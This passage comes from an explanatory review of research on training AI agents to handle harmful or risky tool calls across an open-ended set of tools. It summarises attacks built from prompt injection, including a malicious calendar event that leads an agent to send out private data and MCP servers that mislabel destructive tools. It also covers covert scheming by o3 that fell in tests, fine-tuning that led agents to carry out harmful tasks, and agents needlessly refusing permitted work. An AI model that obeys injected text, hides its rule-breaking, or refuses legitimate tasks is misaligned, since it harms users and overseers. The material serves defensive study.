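Computing this reward requires environments whose final state a program can check. Language models infer a suitable environment from an existing tool-use task, write it as a program with stored data and working tools, and test it. They then generate user tasks, find text fields that an attacker could edit and the agent would later read, and write functions that check the result. An environment costs about $0.59 to generate, a task about $0.03 and an attack about $0.05. At those prices, money is unlikely to limit the variety of training tools.

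Mou and colleagues trained models in 60 environments and tested them in 28 others, with 512 tools. They first fine-tuned the models on successful runs without attacks, then used reinforcement learning in environments with attacks. Their baseline model went through both stages without any attacks. The second test, AgentDojo, comes from other researchers.

| Model and training | Own test: tasks completed | Own test: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
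|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, none | 38% | 25% | 30% | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B, no attacks in training | 69% | 32% | 40% | 13% |
| Qwen3 4B, attacks in training | 71% | 23% | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B, none | 68% | 36% | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, no attacks in training | 74% | 19% | 47% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B, attacks in training | 76% | 18% | 52% | 18% |

On the researchers' own test, attacks on the 8B model succeeded half as often after training, but the baseline shows that nearly all of that improvement came from ordinary practice with tools, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. On AgentDojo, practice alone hardly helped, and including attacks in the training data accounts for most of the improvement in both models. This is fairly good evidence that the training transfers to independently built tools. The models also completed more tasks, so the improvement did not come from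 refusing more.

The test environments seem mostly new. Most concern health or medicine, while the training environments are largely business, media and software systems, though a system for e-commerce product reviews appears in both lists. Mou and colleagues trained on 60 environments and don't report results for other numbers, so it's unclear whether 10 would have worked as well or 600 better.

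They did test new attacks, training the 8B model on three ways of wording the planted instructions and testing it on three others. The attacks' success rate fell from 37.2% in the untrained model to 26.9%. But training without attacks had already lowered it to 28.8%, and training on all six wordings lowered it only to 25.5%. With 87 tasks and three wordings, a difference of 2 points could easily be chance.

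A refusal-only baseline would stop whenever it noticed a planted instruction, so it might resist attacks equally well but complete fewer tasks. The reward gives good reason to expect this, but the study doesn't test it.

### Correcting a thought before it becomes an action

The other three methods change the agent itself. Yang and colleagues instead trained a separate model, based on Qwen3 14B, to edit the agent's reasoning. Before each action, the agent writes a thought describing what it will do next. The separate model reads this thought along with the user's instruction, the tool names, and the earlier thoughts and tool outputs. It rewrites the thought if necessary, and the unchanged agent then chooses its action again.

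The corrector learned by imitation from three kinds of example. It leaves safe, useful thoughts unchanged, redirects those that would lead to harm, and revises needless refusals so the agent resumes its work. SafeAgent's reflection step also replaces unsafe actions with better ones, but uses the results to train the agent.

On average across ten agents, the corrector raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by 18.2 points and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine by 5.4 points. Without the corrector, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused to publish a flattering notice about a student because the request used words like "penetrate" and "exploits", but agreed to a politely worded request that led it to publish cultural stereotypes about her. With it, the model published the notice and declined the other request.

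For four agents, the researchers also tried an untrained corrector of the same kind and Thought-Aligner, an earlier corrector that focuses on safety. In each cell, the first figure is the share of permitted tasks completed and the second is safety on forbidden tasks.

| Agent | No corrector | Untrained corrector | Thought-Aligner | Trained corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% / 99.5% | 46.7% / 87.6% | 32.6% / 99.7% | 57.8% / 99.5% |
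| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% / 91.2% | 56.4% / 89.7% | 51.6% / 95.2% | 58.9% / 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 23.7% / 87.2% | 38.9% / 88.6% | 45.3% / 90.7% | 55.6% / 97.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 38.5% / 83.5% | 41.9% / 83.9% | 37.3% / 88.7% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

The untrained corrector accounts for about 14 points of the 24-point average gain on permitted tasks. Training added the other 10 and raised safety by about 9 points over the untrained version. This is the best evidence among the four studies that training a model to judge actions can improve helpfulness and safety together. Thought-Aligner is the closest to a safety-only baseline, but it is a 7B model with different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training target.

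GPT-5.5's safety over all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, which the table doesn't show. Its safety on routine-looking forbidden tasks didn't change, so the loss must be in the other three kinds, where it averages about 5 points.

This test may include tools that the corrector saw in training. No family (a set of four matched tasks) appears in both training and testing, so the scenarios are new. But the same email or file tool could appear in both sets, and Yang and colleagues don't report the overlap. The same method also generated all the families, so the corrector may have learned patterns in how harm is disguised in them.

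The corrector also sees only the names of the tools, not their descriptions or arguments. If a tool had an uninformative name, the corrector would have to rely on the agent's thought and on earlier outputs. In the two-step formula, the agent supplies much of E and the corrector mainly supplies J. That may help with transfer, because the agent describes its plan in ordinary language, much as SafeKeep presents tools in plain text. But the results therefore provide little evidence about whether the corrector itself can work out what an unfamiliar tool does.

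### Written principles in larger models

Most of the models trained in these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Evidence from larger models comes from work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI used it to reduce covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks rules or hides relevant information. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations outside the training distribution, which included more than 180 environments.

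This suggests that principles can carry over to many new situations in a capable model. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so it may explain part of the fall. The training also targets misbehaviour that the model hides from its user. The results don't show how well a model would recognise a harmful request involving an unfamiliar tool, or whether plain refusal examples would have taught it less.

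### From named tools to screens

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, using a few general actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling. The schema for a click is the same whether the button opens a menu or deletes an account. A model therefore can't tie refusal to a tool's name, but it also can't tell from the schema what an action will do, so it has to predict the effect from what is on the screen.

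If weighing actions generalises better than refusing, the advantage should be larger for these agents, because J could stay the same while E reads a screen instead of a schema. But a model could still learn new shortcuts, such as treating any red button as dangerous. The four studies can't show which would happen, because they all trained and tested agents with named tools, and Mou and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that work through a browser.

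## Can a finite training set cover an open-ended set of APIs?

A training set can't include every tool a deployed model will have access to. It may not need to, because a model that has learned what makes an action harmful can apply that knowledge to a new tool if the schema shows what the tool does. When the schema leaves that out, more refusal data can't supply it. Developers can test a model on a sample of new tools, but the result applies only to similar tools, and only until someone fine-tunes the model again.

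### Why the set of tools stays open

Many applications load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools. The application fetches their schemas while it is running and adds them to the prompt. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that developers downloaded the protocol's software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025.

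The company Ox Security counted 15,465 MCP servers in three public registries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Some servers may appear in more than one registry, but one server can offer many tools, and companies also run private servers that no registry lists. AgentAlign's refusals, by comparison, cover 86 tools. New servers also add new functions. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe one for making music by voice and another that lets a model direct robot dogs and industrial machines.

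Schemas can change after a developer has tested them. The Model Context Protocol specification lets an application reuse a tool list for a set period, but the server may change the list before the period ends. The server should then notify the application, but only if it has advertised that it sends such notices.

Even with a fixed schema, a tool can be safe in one call and harmful in the next, as in these invented examples.

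| What differs | Harmless call | Harmful call |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Delete a temporary file | Delete the company's accounts |
| Permissions | Run a clean-up script that can reach one test folder | Run the same script when it can reach every customer's files |
| Earlier calls | Email a supplier the last file opened, a public price list | Email a supplier the last file opened, a patient's records |

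A training set that somehow included every tool would therefore still miss many harmful calls.

### How many sequences are there?

AgentAlign's 42 abstract capabilities give a sense of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues used chains of one to five actions. If order matters and actions can repeat, the number of possible chains is

42 + 42² + 42³ + 42⁴ + 42⁵ = 133,878,822.

AgentAlign kept 240 of about 134 million possible capability sequences, or about one in 558,000. Adding a single capability would create another 16.6 million sequences. If we count AgentAlign's 86 concrete tools instead of its 42 capabilities, the total is about 4.8 billion. Neither total accounts for arguments or permissions.

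There are too many possible sequences for anyone to write an example of each. This doesn't imply that AgentAlign misses nearly all harmful behaviour, because most of the sequences are meaningless, such as installing the same package five times. Others differ only in the order of two unrelated steps. The 240 chains also aren't a random sample, since each was chosen for a particular kind of harm.

The share of workable harmful plans that AgentAlign covers would be a more useful measure, but nobody knows how many such plans exist. If one sequence in 10,000 were workable, there would be about 13,400 plans, 56 times as many as AgentAlign has. If one in a million were, there would be about 134, and 240 well-chosen chains could include them all. We can't determine which case is closer to the truth from the total number of sequences.

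### How harmless tools can be harmful together

ToolSafety, by Xie and colleagues, kept 2,441 of 10,088 tools, based on whether each tool's own inputs or outputs could carry harmful content. This is a sensible way to find tools that can post threats or return abuse, but it judges tools one at a time, so the dataset can easily miss dangerous combinations.

Suppose an energy company has a tool that takes a customer number and returns the home's hourly electricity use, and another that takes the same number and returns the home's coordinates. A burglar could use the two together to find empty houses. But the screening could discard both tools, because neither accepts free text or returns anything offensive.

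The 10,088 tools form about 50.9 million pairs. Both tools passed the screening in only about 3 million of these, or 6%. Most of the other pairs are surely harmless, and many would never appear in the same prompt, but refusal examples that start from tools that passed the screening are unlikely to include the harmful ones. ToolSafety's multi-step examples combine tools, but the harm in them comes from the last tool's output, not from the combination.

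The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on tool annotations, a prompt injection in a web page, an email or a calendar event can then make the model collect private data and send it to the attacker. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

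The risk of a tool that searches emails depends on the other tools in the session. Users often combine servers from different developers, so a developer can't know which other servers theirs will be used with.

### Why a model may not need to see every tool

Chat models refuse many harmful requests whose exact wording never appeared in their training data. Refusals could extend to unfamiliar tools in the same way if models group tools by what they do. A model would then treat an unfamiliar `settle_invoice` with the same caution as a familiar payment tool, so its training data would need to cover kinds of tools instead of individual ones.

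Grouping tools by their properties can make the problem much smaller. The lethal trifecta has three yes-or-no properties: whether a tool reads private data, whether it reads untrusted content, and whether it can send data out. These sort tools into 2³ = 8 kinds, however many tools there are. During a session, the model only has to keep track of which properties have come up. It could follow a rule such as "don't send anything out after reading both private data and untrusted content" without a list of tools.

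Some results in earlier sections fit this view. ReDiR, trained on file tasks, worked about as well in eight other domains, and Pan and colleagues found that nonsense tool descriptions hardly changed the refusal signal. But in both cases the harm was visible in the conversation, so the models may have ignored the tools instead of grouping them. *Toolcompass* gives a reason to doubt this view, since the model it examined grouped tool calls mainly by application.

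### What a schema can leave out

A model can group tools by function only if it can find out what they do. Two tools could have identical schemas and the same name, `archive_project`, but one copies a project to storage and the other also deletes the original. On the first call, the model's input is the same for both, so it can't tell them apart. If a fraction p of the tools with this schema are dangerous, always proceeding is wrong for p of them and always refusing is wrong for 1 − p. No training set can reduce the error rate below the smaller of these two numbers. To do better, the model needs more information, which it could get by asking the user or trying the tool on a copy of the project.

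MCP servers can provide some of this information through optional hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. Many servers leave these hints out, according to the project's post. When a hint is missing, the protocol's default is the worst case, for example that the tool may be destructive, but applications vary in how strictly they follow this default.

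False hints are more dangerous than missing ones. A malicious server can label a tool as read-only when it actually deletes the user's files. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification therefore requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Training a model to pay closer attention to schemas won't solve this problem, and may make the model easier to deceive.

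An accurate and complete schema may not be enough either. In Kovalenko and Redchych's online shop experiment, describing each tool's effects did little to make the model more careful.

### Telling the two cases apart

To test whether a model groups tools by function, researchers could give it unseen tools whose names don't match what they do. The user's request would have to sound ordinary, such as "tidy up the old customer records", so that the model couldn't use the request alone to decide whether to refuse.

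| Name of the unseen tool | Effect stated in the schema | Model that groups tools by function | Model that relies on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Tool_a2fb` | Deletes records permanently | Asks or refuses | Has no familiar name to go on |
| `view_records` | Deletes records permanently | Asks or refuses | Proceeds |
| `delete_records` | Only displays records | Proceeds | Asks or refuses |

The second and third rows are the most informative, because the two kinds of model would do opposite things there. Another version that left out the effects would show how much of the model's caution came from reading the description.

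Good results on this test would be strong evidence that training data doesn't need to cover every tool, but they wouldn't show how often real schemas leave out important effects. Researchers could measure that by running a random sample of MCP tools in a sandbox and comparing what each one changes with its schema. If, say, 2% of tools had a serious effect that their schemas don't mention, developers couldn't rely on refusal training for those tools, however good the dataset. If the share were close to zero, the model's ability to use schemas would matter much more than the schemas' completeness.

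### What a sample of unseen tools can establish

A developer can also measure failures directly, without knowing how the model generalises. Suppose the developer picks n unseen tools at random, makes one harmful request with each, and observes no unsafe calls. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p with 95% confidence is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

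(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testing 100 tools without a failure puts the limit at about 3%, and testing 300 puts it at 1%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n. Repeating the same request with the same tool adds little evidence.

With a limit of 1%, a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day could still make 100 unsafe calls a day without contradicting the test result.

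The limit also applies only to tools from the population the developer sampled, and tool collections can differ greatly. Xie and colleagues' screening kept 68% of the tools from ToolAlpaca but only 15% of those from ToolBench, although both collections contain real-world tools.

Suppose a model passes a test on 300 tools, but a tenth of the tools it uses in practice come from a different population. In the worst case it fails on all of those, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Testing 3,000 tools from the original population would lower this only to 10.1%. The developer would learn far more from testing a few dozen tools from the new population.

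Random sampling also makes it possible to estimate how often new tools will be of kinds missing from the training set. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of sampled tools that are the only one of their kind. If 40 of 1,000 sampled tools are the only one of their kind, about 4% of further tools should be of new kinds. This again assumes that the further tools come from the same population.

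These calculations also don't apply to attackers, who don't choose tools at random. Someone who publishes a malicious server can try one schema after another until the model makes the unsafe call, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 is little protection if they can make 10,000 attempts.

### How adapting a model to new tools can undo its refusals

Even if a model passes such a test, its refusals may not last. Developers often fine-tune a model further for new tasks, and this can make it less safe even when the new data is harmless. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on demonstrations of benign web tasks and, separately, coding tasks that were also benign.

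Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) report that web training raised Llama 3.1 8B's success on benign tasks by 20 percentage points and the share of harmful tasks it carried out by 38.09 points. The second figure matches the table in an earlier version of their paper, where the share rose from 23.81% to 61.90%. The published version still gives 38.09 in its introduction, but its table shows a rise from 32.88% to 64.38%, or 31.5 points. The figures below come from the published version.

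| Model | Benign web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks carried out | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful coding tasks carried out | Harmful coding tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 22% | 33% → 64% | 26% → 7% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5% → 17% | 21% → 55% | 4% → 4% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% → 7% | 49% → 60% | 3% → 11% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |

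Some of the extra harm on the web comes from the models' greater skill. GLM carried out far more harmful tasks without refusing any less, and Qwen did more harm even though it refused more often. Only Llama clearly refused less often on the web.

The coding results are better evidence that the training weakened refusals, because all three models refused less. Llama also completed the same share of benign coding tasks before and after training (71.77%), but the share of harmful ones it carried out rose by 23 percentage points. The benign and harmful tests used different tasks, so improved skill may still explain part of that rise. The coding training also affected commercial models unequally, cutting Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusals from 20% to 3% but GPT-4o-mini's only from 40% to 37%.

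These models had received only their developers' original safety training. Nobody seems to have tested whether refusals learned from AgentAlign or ToolSafety would survive further training on benign tasks. These refusals might last longer because the model learned them in the format it uses to call tools. Developers could also mix refusal examples into the benign training data, as Xie and colleagues did.

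Hahm and colleagues' own remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), works without retraining the model. It relies on the first few words of a reply, which strongly influence whether the model refuses. When they made the web-trained Llama start every reply with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on benign ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

PING searches for an opening for the model's replies that causes less damage. In each round, GPT-4o writes five candidates, and software scores them on a small set of tasks. The score is the share of harmful tasks the model refuses plus the share of benign tasks it doesn't refuse. High-scoring candidates can serve as examples for the next round. After 20 rounds, PING puts the best of the 100 candidates at the start of every reply. One such opening commits the model to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones.

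PING adds text to the start of a model's reply. On average, it raised refusals of harmful tasks by 66.2 points on the web and 44.6 points in coding, while success on benign tasks fell by only 1.8 points. But Llama still refused only 35.6% of harmful coding tasks, and adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests, raised this to just 39.1%. In a comparison on web tasks, Llama refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when the text came at the start of its reply, but only 14.3% when similar text came at the end of the user's prompt.

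PING may work because the models can still recognise harm after fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from benign requests using a model's activations. In models that went on to carry out harmful tasks, the probe still reacted strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing. But reacting to alarming words is much easier than working out what an unfamiliar tool does. The researchers also chose each opening using tasks from the same benchmarks they tested it on, so the results don't show whether it would work with new tools.

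### Limits outside the model

Training makes a model less likely to attempt a harmful call, while permissions and other checks outside the model can stop the call from taking effect. A payment account with a $100 transfer limit rejects larger transfers regardless of how misleading the tool's schema is or how often someone has fine-tuned the model. For a guarantee that a tool can't leak data, the Model Context Protocol project recommends network controls or a sandbox. A rule outside the model can also prevent harmful combinations of calls, for example by blocking outgoing messages once a session has accessed private data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how administrators can choose which tool connections their organisation's users get. The July 2026 specification from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project puts the tool's name in the header of each request,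 so a gateway between the application and the server can block a tool by name. The specification also makes it easier for a server to ask the user for confirmation before it deletes data. How well these measures work depends on the rules people set. In an Ox Security test that Infosecurity Magazine describes, a user gave a malicious server standing permission after it asked for a harmless file, and the server then obtained a sensitive file without another prompt. Permissions also don't take account of a call's purpose. A harasser is allowed to send email from his own account, so stopping an insulting message still depends on the model or on a check that reads the text.
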